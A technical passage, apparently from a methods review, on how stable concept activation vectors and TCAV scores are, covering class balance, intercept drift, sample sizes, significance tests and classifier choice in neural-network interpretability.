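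In layers with many units, the concept side may lose more recall than this calculation suggests. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) studies data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. Training moves the examples that would otherwise be on the wrong side to the edge of the margin, so training accuracy is 100%. It doesn't shift new examples this way, and the smaller class loses more accuracy on them. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in several real datasets. One contained 512 features from the image classifier ResNet-18 for each of 555 pictures from two classes, such as dogs and deer, with a tenth of the pictures in the smaller class. Many CAV example sets are about that size. In such a case, recall on the training images would look perfect, so the analyst has to measure it on held-out concept images.

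### The intercept as references grow without bound

Wenkmann and Garreau assume that the weights settle as the number of references N grows, and that N·exp(α) approaches a finite constant, where α is the intercept. For large N the intercept is then roughly a constant minus log N, so it goes to minus infinity while the direction settles. The result goes back to work by Owen in 2007, which *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (2022) also uses. Glasserman and Li extend it from logistic regression to a broad class of linear classifiers.

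Because the limiting w has a finite length, each tenfold increase in N moves the boundary by the same distance, 2.3/‖w‖. In the example above, the boundary reaches the centre of the concept cloud at e⁸, or about 3,000, references per concept image. Recall is then 50%, and it falls further with more references. Adding references to stabilise the direction may therefore make the classifier reject most concept images.

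The effect is noticeable at ordinary sample sizes too. Wenkmann and Garreau vary N from 10 to 300. If the simple formula held and the number of concept images, n, stayed fixed, the change in class balance alone would lower the intercept by about log 30 = 3.4 over that range. They report how much the weights, directional derivatives and TCAV scores vary, but not how much the boundary's location does. A study of the boundary's location would have to keep N/n constant, or at least add log(N/n) back to each intercept.

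### Retrieval with 50 random seeds

Soni and colleagues provided early evidence that CAVs can vary widely between runs. They fine-tuned the image classifier VGG16 on 20 ImageNet categories and fitted a CAV for "tail" in a late layer with each of 50 random seeds. They used each CAV to retrieve pictures from two cat categories. Recall averaged 52% but ranged from 18% to 86%, with a standard deviation of 20.85 percentage points.

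The modified method first changes every concept example and random example slightly, in the direction that raises the network's score for the class it already predicts. This is meant to push the two groups of activations apart. The method then fits ten classifiers with different random examples and averages their weights. Average recall for "tail" rose to 81%, the range narrowed to 62–90%, and the standard deviation fell to 6.4 points. The paper's abstract attributes this fall to an additional step, which draws the non-concept examples from directions perpendicular to the concept activations. However, the paper's results show a standard deviation of 6.4 points without that step and 12.88 points with it.

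The standard deviation also fell for the other concepts, "fins" and "fur", and in two other networks. (The "fur" results for VGG16 and AlexNet are identical in every figure, which may be a copying error.) It is less clear which step caused the drop. Averaging ten independent fits divides the standard deviation of the noise in each weight by √10, and 20.85/√10 is 6.6. Recall doesn't depend on the weights so simply, but averaging alone might explain much of the improvement. Soni and colleagues don't report results for averaging only.

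The original spread may also be larger than most analysts would see, because the non-concept examples were random noise instead of photographs and the classifiers used the perceptron loss. That loss is zero once every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, so fitting can stop at any boundary that separates the two sets.

These recall figures are weak evidence of where the boundary was, because Soni and colleagues rank the test images without using an intercept. They don't state the cut-off. If they retrieved a fixed number of top-ranked images, recall tests only the direction. If they retrieved every image with a positive inner product, recall tests a boundary through the origin, which is generally not the one the classifier learned. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the ranking was unstable, but it doesn't measure how much the fitted boundary moved.

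Later CAV studies that report boundary location or label agreement appear to be rare. In their work on knowledge graphs, Tětková and colleagues measured label agreement between flat and curved classifiers, not between two runs. They also used the CAV classifiers for "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle" to label images of narrower concepts, such as cycling or apples. The share of images that a classifier accepted varied so much from layer to layer that they consider CAVs "more stable as directions than as classifiers". A shifting boundary would produce this pattern, but they don't report the boundary's position, and variation between layers doesn't establish variation between runs.

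*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) studies whole neural networks and measures variability from the randomness of the learning algorithm separately from variability from the training data. A study of CAVs could do the same by reporting label agreement once for new fitting seeds and once for new example sets.

### Fixing the balance and setting the threshold

The simplest precaution is to use the same number of concept images and the same number of references in every run. If there are many more references than concept images, the analyst can discard some, but this makes the direction noisier. Another option is to keep all the data and give each concept image more weight in the fit. For separable data, Lyu and colleagues recommend building the class sizes into the loss function so that the two classes get different margins.

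For CAVs it is often easier to keep w, discard the fitted b and choose a new threshold on held-out images. The analyst computes v·a for each held-out image, where v is the CAV at length 1, and picks a threshold t by a rule decided in advance. The new intercept is −t‖w‖. Two rules are practical:

- Put t halfway between the averages of the held-out concept images and the held-out references. In the class-balance example this gives 2.0 whatever the ratio in the training set.
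- Put t where a chosen share of held-out references, such as 5%, is above it. In the example this gives 1.64 and a recall of 99.1%.

The halfway rule gives a less noisy threshold than the 5% rule. With 50 held-out images of each kind, the threshold's standard error in the example is 0.10 under the halfway rule and about 0.30 under the 5% rule. With 200 of each, the errors are 0.05 and 0.15. The 5% rule is still preferable if false alarms are especially harmful, because it controls their rate directly. If the analyst knows how common the concept will be in use, the threshold should reflect that too. For example, a threshold of 2.58 would be right for a concept that appears in one image in eleven.

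Label agreement should then be measured on a third set of images, not used for fitting or for choosing the threshold. Computing it with both the original and the new thresholds helps show why runs disagree. If two runs agree much better with the new thresholds, their boundaries had mainly shifted. If agreement on the concept images stays low, as it would for the fabric-only and fences-only classifiers, the directions differ and a new threshold won't help.

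## How many examples and repeat runs are needed

Adding images makes a CAV more stable, but reference images and concept images remove different errors. An analyst with 50 striped pictures can download thousands of random photographs as reference images, and the vector will soon stop depending on which photographs were used, though it will still depend on the 50 striped pictures.

### The 1/N theorem

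Wenkmann and Garreau prove how fast a CAV settles as the analyst adds references. They keep n concept images fixed, draw N references at random, and fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Write w_N for the fitted weights (they write β_N) and w_∞ for the vector that these weights approach. Then, as N grows,

√N (w_N − w_∞) → Normal(0, V)

As N grows, the error w_N − w_∞ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and √N(w_N − w_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix V. For large N, the covariance of w_N is therefore about V/N, provided that rare, extreme fits don't dominate the average. Using ten times as many references cuts the variance to about a tenth and the typical error to about a third.

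The theorem has four assumptions:

- The references surround the average concept activation. In every direction from that average, at least a minimum share of references lies beyond some minimum distance. Without a penalty, an empty side would let the weights grow without limit.
- The intercept b falls in step with log N, as described in the previous section, so that N·exp(b) approaches a finite constant.
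- The weights w_N approach a fixed vector w_∞.
- Extreme activations are rare. Any layer with bounded activations meets this condition, and so does a Gaussian cloud.

The third assumption matters most, because the theorem assumes that the vector settles and only gives the speed. Wenkmann and Garreau check the assumptions in the notebooks that accompany their code. Their published plot for the first assumption shows activations on two axes, with points on all sides of the average. There could still be an empty side in a direction the plot doesn't show. This may not matter much, because the proof uses only the other three assumptions.

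The equations in the proof also determine what w_∞ depends on. With unlimited references, the concept images affect the vector only through their number and their average activation x̄. If the references form a Gaussian cloud with centre m₀ and covariance S₀, the limit works out as

w_∞ = (S₀ + (λ/n) I)⁻¹ (x̄ − m₀)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. Apart from the penalty, this is the earlier formula for two Gaussian clouds, with the sample average x̄ in place of the true centre m₁. Any error in x̄ therefore remains in w_∞.

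The theorem applies when N grows and the number of coordinates stays the same. Analysts usually have far fewer images than coordinates, so the experiments matter at least as much as the proof. The mean-difference CAV is the exception, because its variance falls as exactly 1/N for any N.

### Does the variance fall as predicted?

Wenkmann and Garreau tested the prediction for N from 10 to 300, with 50 CAVs per value and ten repeats, as described earlier. They used four types of data:

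- Images, with stripes, zigzags and dots as concepts, mainly in ResNet-50.
- A table of personal data, with "male" and "female" as concepts, in a small network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000.
- Film reviews, with positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts, in a sentiment classifier and a small language model.
- Images paired with text, in the vision-language models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

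They conclude that variability falls roughly as 1/N in all of these. But they also fitted curves of the form A/N + B to many of the results, and the theorem implies that B should be zero. The next table uses their curves for the second of ResNet-50's four blocks.

| Method | Fitted curve | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
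| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Linear support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

A pure 1/N law would give a 30-fold reduction. The mean-difference CAV comes close, but the support vector machine hardly improves. In the first layer of the income network, its variance for "female" fell only from 0.75 to 0.61. B is extrapolated from a limited range of N, so the variance could still fall further at larger N. The theorem may need more than 300 references to apply, and stochastic gradient descent may add noise. Whatever the cause, an analyst who uses the original software's default classifier shouldn't count on halving the variance by doubling the references.

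Their theorem for the support vector machine also has a more basic problem. That classifier minimises the average loss over all N + n images, plus a penalty on w. If n stays fixed as N grows, the concept images' share of the average, n/(N + n), goes to zero. In the limit, w = 0 and b = −1 give a total loss of zero, so the limiting vector has no direction. Giving the two classes equal total weight in the fit would avoid this. The problem concerns very large N and probably had little effect on the experiments.

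### The limit set by the concept images

In those experiments the concept images never changed. If both kinds of image are new in each run, the summed variance of a mean-difference CAV is

T = tr(S₁)/n + tr(S₀)/N

where S₁ and S₀ are the covariances of the concept and reference activations, and tr adds up the variances on the diagonal. *α-TCAV* derives this split and points out that with unlimited references only the concept images' part remains.

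The earlier example has 2,000 coordinates, each with variance 1, and centres 10 apart. In that example, 50 concept images contribute 2,000/50 = 40 to T. The table gives the expected cosine similarity between two runs when only the references are new, and when both the references and the concept images are new.

| References | T | Same concept images | New concept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
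| 200 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 40 | 1 | 0.71 |

Two analysts with different sets of 50 striped images from the same source would typically get vectors at least 44 degrees apart, no matter how many references they used.

The two cosines are related. If h is the cosine with the same concept images and c the cosine with new ones, then

c = 1 − (1 − h) × [1 + (tr(S₁)/n) / (tr(S₀)/N)]

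With equally many images on both sides and equal spreads, this simplifies to c = 2h − 1.

Tětková and colleagues report cosines of the first kind. They drew ten random reference sets for each of three concepts in two image networks and two text networks, usually with 200 examples per side. The average cosines ranged from 0.59, for "sport" in the text network BERT, to 0.86, for "motor vehicle" in the text network RoBERTa. They describe this as high robustness. With new concept examples, the formula gives corresponding cosines of only 0.18 and 0.72. These estimates are probably too low, because the vectors came from support vector machines fitted by stochastic gradient descent, and the formula treats any noise from the fitting as reference noise. Still, the measured cosines are better read as upper bounds on the cosines with new concept examples.

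A separate experiment used 30, 50, 200 and 1,000 examples per concept, but measured accuracy, not cosine similarity. Accuracy was fairly low with 30 or 50 examples, and for some concepts it was unstable from layer to layer. It became steadier with larger sets and was highest with 1,000. These results give a minimum number of examples for labelling images but provide little evidence about the vectors' directions.

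In an additional experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples, drawing them from one pool and leaving the reference procedure unchanged. The CAVs became more stable with more examples in all four types of data. Part of that improvement may come from larger draws from a small pool sharing more images.

### Examples per dimension

It is tempting to ask for a fixed number of examples per dimension. If every coordinate has variance σ², the formula for the mean-difference CAV gives

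T / D² = (dσ² / D²) × (1/n + 1/N)

where d is the number of coordinates and D the distance between the two centres. The ratio of examples to dimensions matters, but only in combination with D. With 50 images per side in 2,000 dimensions, one image per 40 dimensions, the expected cosine between independent runs is 0.24 if the centres are 5 apart, 0.56 if they are 10 apart and 0.83 if they are 20 apart.

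Doubling the number of coordinates doubles the number of images needed if the new coordinates don't respond to the concept. If they respond as strongly as the old ones, D² doubles too and the same number of images is enough. The number needed also depends on the variance of each coordinate, not just on d. In the earlier layer where 10 of 2,048 coordinates had a variance of 100, the variances add up to 3,038, so that layer needs about 1.5 times as many images as one where every variance is 1.

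### Why a TCAV score can stay unstable

The derivative S(x) for one zebra picture is linear in the CAV, so its variance also falls as 1/N. *α-TCAV* models S(x) over repeated draws as normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/N. Under this model, the picture counts as positive with probability Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| μ/σ | N = 100 | N = 400 | N = 10,000 |
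|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a picture with a small nonzero μ to get the same sign 98% of the time, the analyst needs about 4(σ/μ)² images, which is 40,000 when μ/σ = 0.01. If μ = 0, the sign stays random however many images the analyst collects.

The whole score is more stable when fewer pictures have derivatives near zero. All the pictures share one CAV, so an error in it can shift many derivatives in the same direction. If the derivatives of 100 zebra pictures are evenly spread between −1 and 1, an error that shifts them all by 0.1 changes the sign of about five and changes the score by 0.05. Smaller errors change proportionally fewer signs, so the variance of the score also falls as 1/N. But if some pictures have a limiting derivative of exactly zero, the score keeps varying however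 large N gets, as in the earlier example with ten borderline pictures out of 50.

The curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted suggest that borderline pictures only partly explain the levelling-off. In the ResNet-50 block from the earlier table, the standard deviation of the TCAV score at N = 300 was about 0.02 for mean-difference CAVs, 0.04 for logistic regression and 0.06 for the support vector machine. The methods with less stable vectors also had less stable scores, so some of the remaining variance may come from vectors that were still changing. In a later layer of the film-review classifier, with logistic regression, the standard deviation was 0.15, enough to move a score from 0.6 to 0.45.

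Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, found another case where more examples didn't help a score based on signs. They trained networks to recognise either objects or the scenes behind them. They then compared each concept's score in a network that had to recognise it with its highest score in a network for which it was irrelevant. As they increased the number of examples per CAV, the ordinary TCAV score did not consistently get better at telling the two networks apart, but an alternative score did. The alternative measures how much the class score drops when the activations move back along the CAV, so a tiny effect adds little to it.

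### Repeated runs and significance tests

Wenkmann and Garreau describe the repeated fits that Kim and colleagues introduced. The analyst splits the random images into k separate batches, fits a CAV to each batch using the same concept images, and averages the k TCAV scores. The t-statistic is the difference between this average and the value for no effect, divided by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √k.

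Schrouff and colleagues noticed that the published method tests the scores against a fixed 0.5, while the code tests them against the scores of CAVs fitted to random images. They followed the code after consulting the method's authors. The code's test seems safer because a derivative of exactly zero doesn't count as positive, so a meaningless vector's scores can average below 0.5.

Both versions can find a meaningless concept significant when every run uses the same concept images. Suppose an analyst labels 50 random photographs as a "concept". Their average activation will differ by chance from that of other random photographs, and this difference will be present in every run. If the scores average 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a test against 0.5 gives t = 4.4 with 30 runs and t = 18 with 500. Both results are highly significant, and adding runs only strengthens the false finding.

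A fairer test treats the concept set as the unit of analysis. The analyst replaces the concept images with each of 100 different sets of random images and repeats the full procedure to get an average score for each set. If many of these averages are at least as far from 0.5 as the real concept's average, the real result is not evidence of an effect.

Schrouff and colleagues propose a permutation test for the classifier itself. They draw 100 bootstrap samples of the example set and, for each sample, fit one CAV with the correct labels and ten with the concept and non-concept labels shuffled. They keep the concept only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled CAVs classify held-out examples at least as well as the real ones. The shuffled CAVs also provide a baseline for the scores. The threshold should be stricter when an analyst tests several concepts.

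A statistically significant TCAV score doesn't establish that the network uses the concept. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, independently of their orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly. TCAV scores for colour were still significant in two of three layers, even after correction for multiple tests. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but the TCAV score uses only their signs.

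### Many small runs or one large one

The uncontroversial advice for getting a stable direction is to fit one CAV to all the available images, but the two most detailed analyses disagree on how to get a stable TCAV score.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs of modest size. They argue that reducing N, the number of random examples per run, often has little effect on the variance of a single run's score, while averaging k runs divides the variance by k. To test this, they divided 2,000 random images into different numbers of batches and found that the variance of the average score fell as the number of batches rose.

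*α-TCAV* argues against dividing the images into batches, because a CAV trained on fewer images is noisier. This raises the variance of some of the scores being averaged and pulls them towards 0.5. The table applies the paper's normal model to two pictures. The mean derivative is two standard deviations above zero for the "clear" picture when one CAV uses all the images, and zero for the "neutral" picture.

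| Runs | Average score, clear picture | Variance, clear picture | Variance, neutral picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.022 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

Splitting makes the score for the neutral picture much less variable and leaves its average at 0.5. For the clear picture, the score varies more with four runs than with one, and 16 runs pull it far enough towards 0.5 that a strong effect looks moderate. Wenkmann and Garreau measured only the variance, so their experiment couldn't detect this pull. It should be weaker in their design than in the table, because they split only the references and used all the concept images in every run.

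The alternative in *α-TCAV* is to fit one CAV to everything and replace the count of positive signs with a smooth score. For each picture, the analyst divides the derivative by its standard deviation τ(x) over repeated samples, which gives t(x) = S(x)/τ(x). The score for the class is the average of

Φ(q × t(x))

where q controls how sharply the score changes around zero. A very large q gives the ordinary TCAV score. With q = 1, each picture contributes the probability that its true derivative is positive, if all values were equally plausible beforehand. With q = 1/√(k − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of k separate runs, and *α-TCAV* proves that its variance is no larger. For a neutral picture it is about a third lower.

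For a mean-difference CAV, τ(x) is easy to compute. If g is the gradient for the picture, then

τ(x)² = (variance of g·a over the concept images)/n + (variance of g·a over the references)/N

with S(x) computed from the unscaled w.

In the earlier example with ten zebra pictures, the derivatives ranged from 1.3 to −0.6, and the TCAV score was 0.7. If τ is 0.2 for every picture, the smooth score with q = 1 is 0.68. If one picture's derivative changes from 0.05 to −0.05, the TCAV score drops to 0.6, but the smooth score drops only to 0.66.

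The evidence for the smooth score comes from a test on bird photographs in *α-TCAV*, with ten attributes, ten species and a ResNet-18 whose new classification head was trained three times. The test used totals of 40, 160 and 400 images, with 250 new samples of images in each setting, and compared the smooth scores with an ordinary TCAV score and with the average of five runs. The smooth score that imitates the five-run average had the lowest variance, and the ordinary score had the highest. All of the variances fell with more images, though generally more slowly than 1/N. The order of the concepts hardly changed.

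The proof assumes normal sampling noise with an exactly known covariance, so the guarantee may not hold with an estimated τ(x). The smooth score also accounts only for sampling error. With q = 1, it did well when judged against a CAV from a large pooled set of birds, but the softer version was generally more robust when the reference CAV gave each species equal weight. The mixture of species had affected the direction, which no choice of q can correct.

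For mean-difference CAVs, one large fit with a smooth score seems better supported than repeated runs. Wenkmann and Garreau compared repeated runs with a single ordinary score, so their results aren't evidence against a smooth one. For other classifiers, which have no simple formula for τ(x), repeated runs are still a practical way to estimate it. Each run should use new concept images as well as new references.

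### Choosing n, N and the number of runs

The following procedure is for a mean-difference CAV, with an adjustment for fitted classifiers in step 5.

1. Decide how well two independent example sets should agree. A cosine of 0.9 is an ambitious target for a direction that will be used for steering.
2. Run a pilot with the concept images already available. The 40 to 60 images that Mikriukov and colleagues recommend are enough for this. Add about ten references per concept image, which makes the references' part of T about a tenth of the concept images' part if their spreads are equal. More references than that bring little benefit.
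3. Compute T from the variances, and estimate the squared distance between the centres as D² = ‖w‖² − T. In the 2,000-dimensional example with 50 concept images and 500 references, T is 44 and ‖w‖² is about 144, so D² is about 100.
4. Calculate the number of concept images for a target cosine c and r references per concept image:

   n = [c / (1 − c)] × [tr(S₁) + tr(S₀)/r] / D²

With ten references per concept image, a target cosine of c = 0.9 requires 9 × 2,200/100 = 198 concept images and about 2,000 references, while a target of 0.8 requires 88 concept images. If only 100 concept images exist, no number of references can raise the cosine above 0.83, and the analyst should report that limit. For logistic regression or a support vector machine, the analyst should check the prediction by measuring c on separate halves of the data at several sizes, doubling the numbers of concept images and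 references together. If sampling error is the only problem, 1/c − 1 should roughly halve each time. If it stops falling, more images won't help until the analyst has improved the fitting procedure. Logistic regression with ten references per concept image also needs a new threshold before it can label images. About 30 runs are enough to measure variability, because the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from k independent runs is about 1/√(2(k − 1)), which is 24% for 10 runs, 13% for 30 and 10% for 50. Each run needs new concept images, or the result will measure only the variation due to the references. For a TCAV score, the analyst should fit one CAV to all the images and report the smooth score with the share of pictures for which t(x) is between −2 and 2, since their sign could easily change. An analyst who prefers to average ordinary scores can choose k from their standard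 deviation. For example, reducing a standard deviation of 0.15 to a standard error of 0.03 takes (0.15/0.03)² = 25 runs. In both cases, the analyst should compare the result with scores from many sets of random images before calling it significant.

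## Choosing the classifier that produces the direction

Two CAVs trained on identical images can differ because some fitting procedures return a different vector each time they run. Even without this randomness, the choice of procedure matters because a linear classifier and a difference of means generally have different target directions, and changing the example set can change one target but not the other.

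### Variation from fitting alone

The seed affects penalised logistic regression and penalised linear support vector machines only if the solver stops before it reaches the single best w. The mean-difference CAV has no fitting seed because computing it requires no learning (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

Without a penalty, there may be no best w. Suppose w = (1, 0) and b = −2, so that a striped image at (4, 0) scores 2 and a reference at (0, 0) scores −2. The logistic loss for each image is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127. Doubling w and b lowers it to 0.018, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.0003. Every further increase also lowers the loss, so w grows until the solver reaches its iteration limit or its tolerance. This happens whenever a flat boundary separates the examples perfectly, as one almost always does with a few hundred images and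 100,352 coordinates. The direction of w settles if gradient descent runs long enough, but so slowly that the stopping point can still affect it.

Analysts use stochastic gradient descent because it is fast, but stopping it early makes the results vary with the random seed. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) compared three solvers for the linear support vector machine, and stochastic gradient descent performed best.

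To find out which case applies, the analyst can refit the same example set with about ten seeds, then refit it with a much stricter tolerance and a higher iteration limit. The second step is needed because a deterministic solver that stops early gives the same unfinished vector for every seed.

| Result of refitting | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds agree, and a longer fit doesn't change w | The solver has reached the single best w | None needed |
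| w keeps getting longer in longer fits | Separable examples and no penalty | Add a penalty |
| Seeds disagree, but less so in longer fits | Early stopping | Fit for longer or use a deterministic solver |

The same refits measure how much of the total variation comes from fitting. Suppose the mean pairwise cosine is 0.9 when only the seed changes and 0.6 when the example set changes too. For vectors of length 1, the trace of the covariance matrix is 1 minus the mean pairwise cosine. The traces are therefore 0.1 and 0.4, so fitting accounts for about a quarter of the variance.

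A random seed can also control which data are sampled. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating Neural Space* that support vector machines are sensitive to the seed, but in their two-dimensional demonstration each seed draws new data points, so the result doesn't isolate the variation caused by fitting the classifier.

The strength of the penalty can also vary between runs. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for estimating steering directions, tunes it on validation data to make linear classifiers more stable when there are few examples and many dimensions. If many values give nearly the same accuracy, tuning separately in each run may select very different penalties and therefore different directions. Tuning once and using the same value in every run avoids this.

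### Separating the examples or following the concept

Suppose that stripes raise the activation of unit 1 by 2 on average and don't affect unit 2, so the mean difference is (2, 0). Within each group, each unit has a variance of 1 and the two units have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both also respond to the picture's brightness.

Unit 2 carries no information about stripes by itself, but it helps estimate how much of unit 1's activation is due to brightness. Subtracting 0.8 times unit 2 from unit 1 lowers the standard deviation within each group from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the gap between the group means at 2. With a boundary halfway between the means, accuracy rises from 84% to 95%. The best separating direction is therefore (1, −0.8), which agrees with the earlier formula S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀).

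This vector is better for labelling pictures, but it describes stripes poorly because striped pictures don't have lower activations in unit 2. Steering along it would lower unit 2's activation for reasons unrelated to stripes. Pahde and colleagues call a vector that separates the two sets of pictures a "filter" and one that follows the concept's own effect on activations a "pattern". The distinction comes from brain-imaging research.

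Now suppose a second example set has the same mean difference but a correlation of −0.8. Its best separating direction is (1, 0.8), and the cosine similarity between the two is

(1 − 0.64) / (1 + 0.64) = 0.22

or an angle of 77 degrees. The mean differences are both (2, 0) and agree exactly. More images wouldn't bring the separating vectors together, because these are the directions that unlimited images would give. The first classifier's accuracy also falls from 95% to 72% on the second set, while the mean difference stays at 84% on both.

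Pahde and colleagues derive a general version of this example. The concept points along (1, 0), noise with variance 1 runs along (sin τ, cos τ), and further noise has variance σ² in every direction. The vector with the least noise for a given gap between the groups is

(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

With τ = 45° and σ² = 0.125, this is (1, −0.8) again.

A penalty moves a separating vector towards the mean difference. One common form of penalty adds a constant k to every variance in S, as in Wenkmann and Garreau's formula for the limiting vector. In the example, the two directions become (1 + k, −0.8) and (1 + k, 0.8), and their cosine rises from 0.22 at k = 0 to 0.72 at k = 1 and 0.95 at k = 4. With a very strong penalty, both vectors point along the mean difference. Some of the stability gained from a stronger penalty may therefore come from estimating a different direction.

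*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses continuum regression, another family of methods, to move gradually from filter to pattern. On Waterbirds, a set of bird images whose backgrounds are misleading clues to the type of bird, results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the pattern. This supports using the pattern to specify a concept, but the evidence comes from one dataset and doesn't measure agreement between runs.

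For the same reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built their steering directions from average states rather than classifier weights. Their classifiers could predict which of a language model's internal states would lead to a correct answer, but the weights also cancel noise and generally don't point along the difference between the groups.

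### The pattern-CAV formula

A linear classifier predicts the label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues reverse this and predict each unit's activation from the label t. The slopes of these regressions, one per unit, form the pattern-CAV:

h = [1 / (|X| σₜ²)] × Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

The sum runs over the |X| images in the example set, ā is the average activation vector, t̄ is the average label, and σₜ² is the variance of the labels. Each coordinate of h is the covariance between one unit's activation and the label, divided by σₜ².

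Let t be 1 for concept images and 0 for references, and let p be the share of concept images. If the two groups have average activations m₁ and m₀, then ā = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀. The covariance is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − ā) − (1 − p)p(m₀ − ā) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The variance of the labels is p(1 − p), so h = m₁ − m₀. With the labels 1 and −1, h is half as long but has the same direction. For ordinary example sets, the pattern-CAV is therefore the same as the mean-difference CAV. The longer formula is useful when the labels are graded, such as the share of each picture that stripes cover.

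Noise that is unrelated to the label doesn't change the expected value of h, but it adds sampling error. Multiplying a unit's activations by a constant multiplies its entry in the pattern by that constant and divides its weight in an unpenalised classifier by the same constant. If the concept moves two units by (1, 1) and the first unit is multiplied by 10, the concept's effect and the pattern both become (10, 1). A classifier with weights (1, 1) needs weights (0.1, 1) to give the same scores, so its cosine with the concept's effect drops from 1 to 0.20. Standardising the activations before fitting often helps a classifier for this reason, but the analyst must then divide its weights by the standard deviations before comparing runs in the original coordinates.

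### When an unrelated feature shifts the means

Mean differences can also disagree. Suppose unit 2 responds to outdoor scenes. One analyst's striped pictures show outdoor scenes more often than the references do, and the other's show them less often. The mean differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Again, more images from the same sources won't remove the disagreement.

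What a classifier does in this situation depends on the variation within each group. The table compares the two methods, assuming unlimited images and no penalty.

| Mean differences in the two sets | Variation within each group | Cosine, mean differences | Cosine, separating vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (2, 0) | Variances 1, correlation 0.8 in one set and −0.8 in the other | 1 | 0.22 |
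| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | Variances 1, no correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | Variances 1 and 25, no correlation | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | Variances 1, correlation 0.8 in both sets | 0.60 | 0.96 |

In the third row, outdoor scenes are common in both groups and unit 2 varies widely, so it predicts the label poorly. The classifier gives it little weight, and both vectors point almost exactly along (1, 0). Here the classifier is more consistent and more accurate than the mean difference.

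The fourth row looks nearly as good, but the two vectors are 27 and 43 degrees from (1, 0), on the same side. The shared correlation pulls both in the same wrong direction, so their agreement doesn't make the classifier the better choice.

The most direct way to correct shifted means is to use a better-matched example set. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* states that other features must vary independently of the concept in the data used to estimate the direction. A balanced set can meet this condition even if the features always occurred together in the network's training data. Paired examples go further, because subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever they share.

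### Tests with a known concept direction

To compare CAVs with a true direction, Pahde and colleagues made datasets in which they could add or remove the concept:

- Skin-lesion photographs, with a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- X-rays of hands for estimating age, with higher brightness in 20% of the images from one age group.
- Artificial pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by one body part while the other parts vary at random.

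They took the difference between a picture's activations with and without the concept as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern-CAV had a higher average cosine with this direction than the support vector machine, which separated the examples better. The comparison somewhat favours the pattern-CAV, because the pattern-CAV and the average difference between paired pictures are both differences of means. But the paired difference is still the right standard for steering, because it describes how the concept changes the activations.

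Pattern-CAVs were also more robust to having fewer concept images and to wrong labels. Wrong labels affect them less because, if a share q of the "concept" examples are really ordinary references, the expected mean difference shrinks to (1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) but keeps the same direction.

In the bird test, each network had to rely on the part that defined the class, so TCAV scores should have been far from 0.5. With pattern-CAVs, the average distance from 0.5 reached its maximum of 0.5 in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. CAVs from classifiers fell short, although most of the classifiers labelled over 90% of new images correctly. In ResNet-18, every method reached the maximum. But the measure treats scores of 0 and 1 alike, so it doesn't show whether the sign was right.

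The largest practical difference appeared when Pahde and colleagues used CAVs to stop networks from relying on the timestamp. They trained each network further with a penalty on the squared directional derivative along the CAV, then measured accuracy on skin-lesion images that all had timestamps.

| Network | No correction | Support vector machine | Best of four classifiers | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
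| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gain over the best classifier is large only in VGG16, where accuracy on images without timestamps fell from 0.82 to 0.80. For plasters, which occur naturally in the skin-lesion images, all the methods gave similar accuracy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, independently tested the same kind of correction on small datasets with strong misleading clues. The most reliable method in their comparison adds altered images to the training data and doesn't use CAVs.

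These experiments measure how close a vector is to the true direction, which limits how much two runs can disagree but doesn't determine how much they do. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction, their cosine with each other can be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.

### FastCAV

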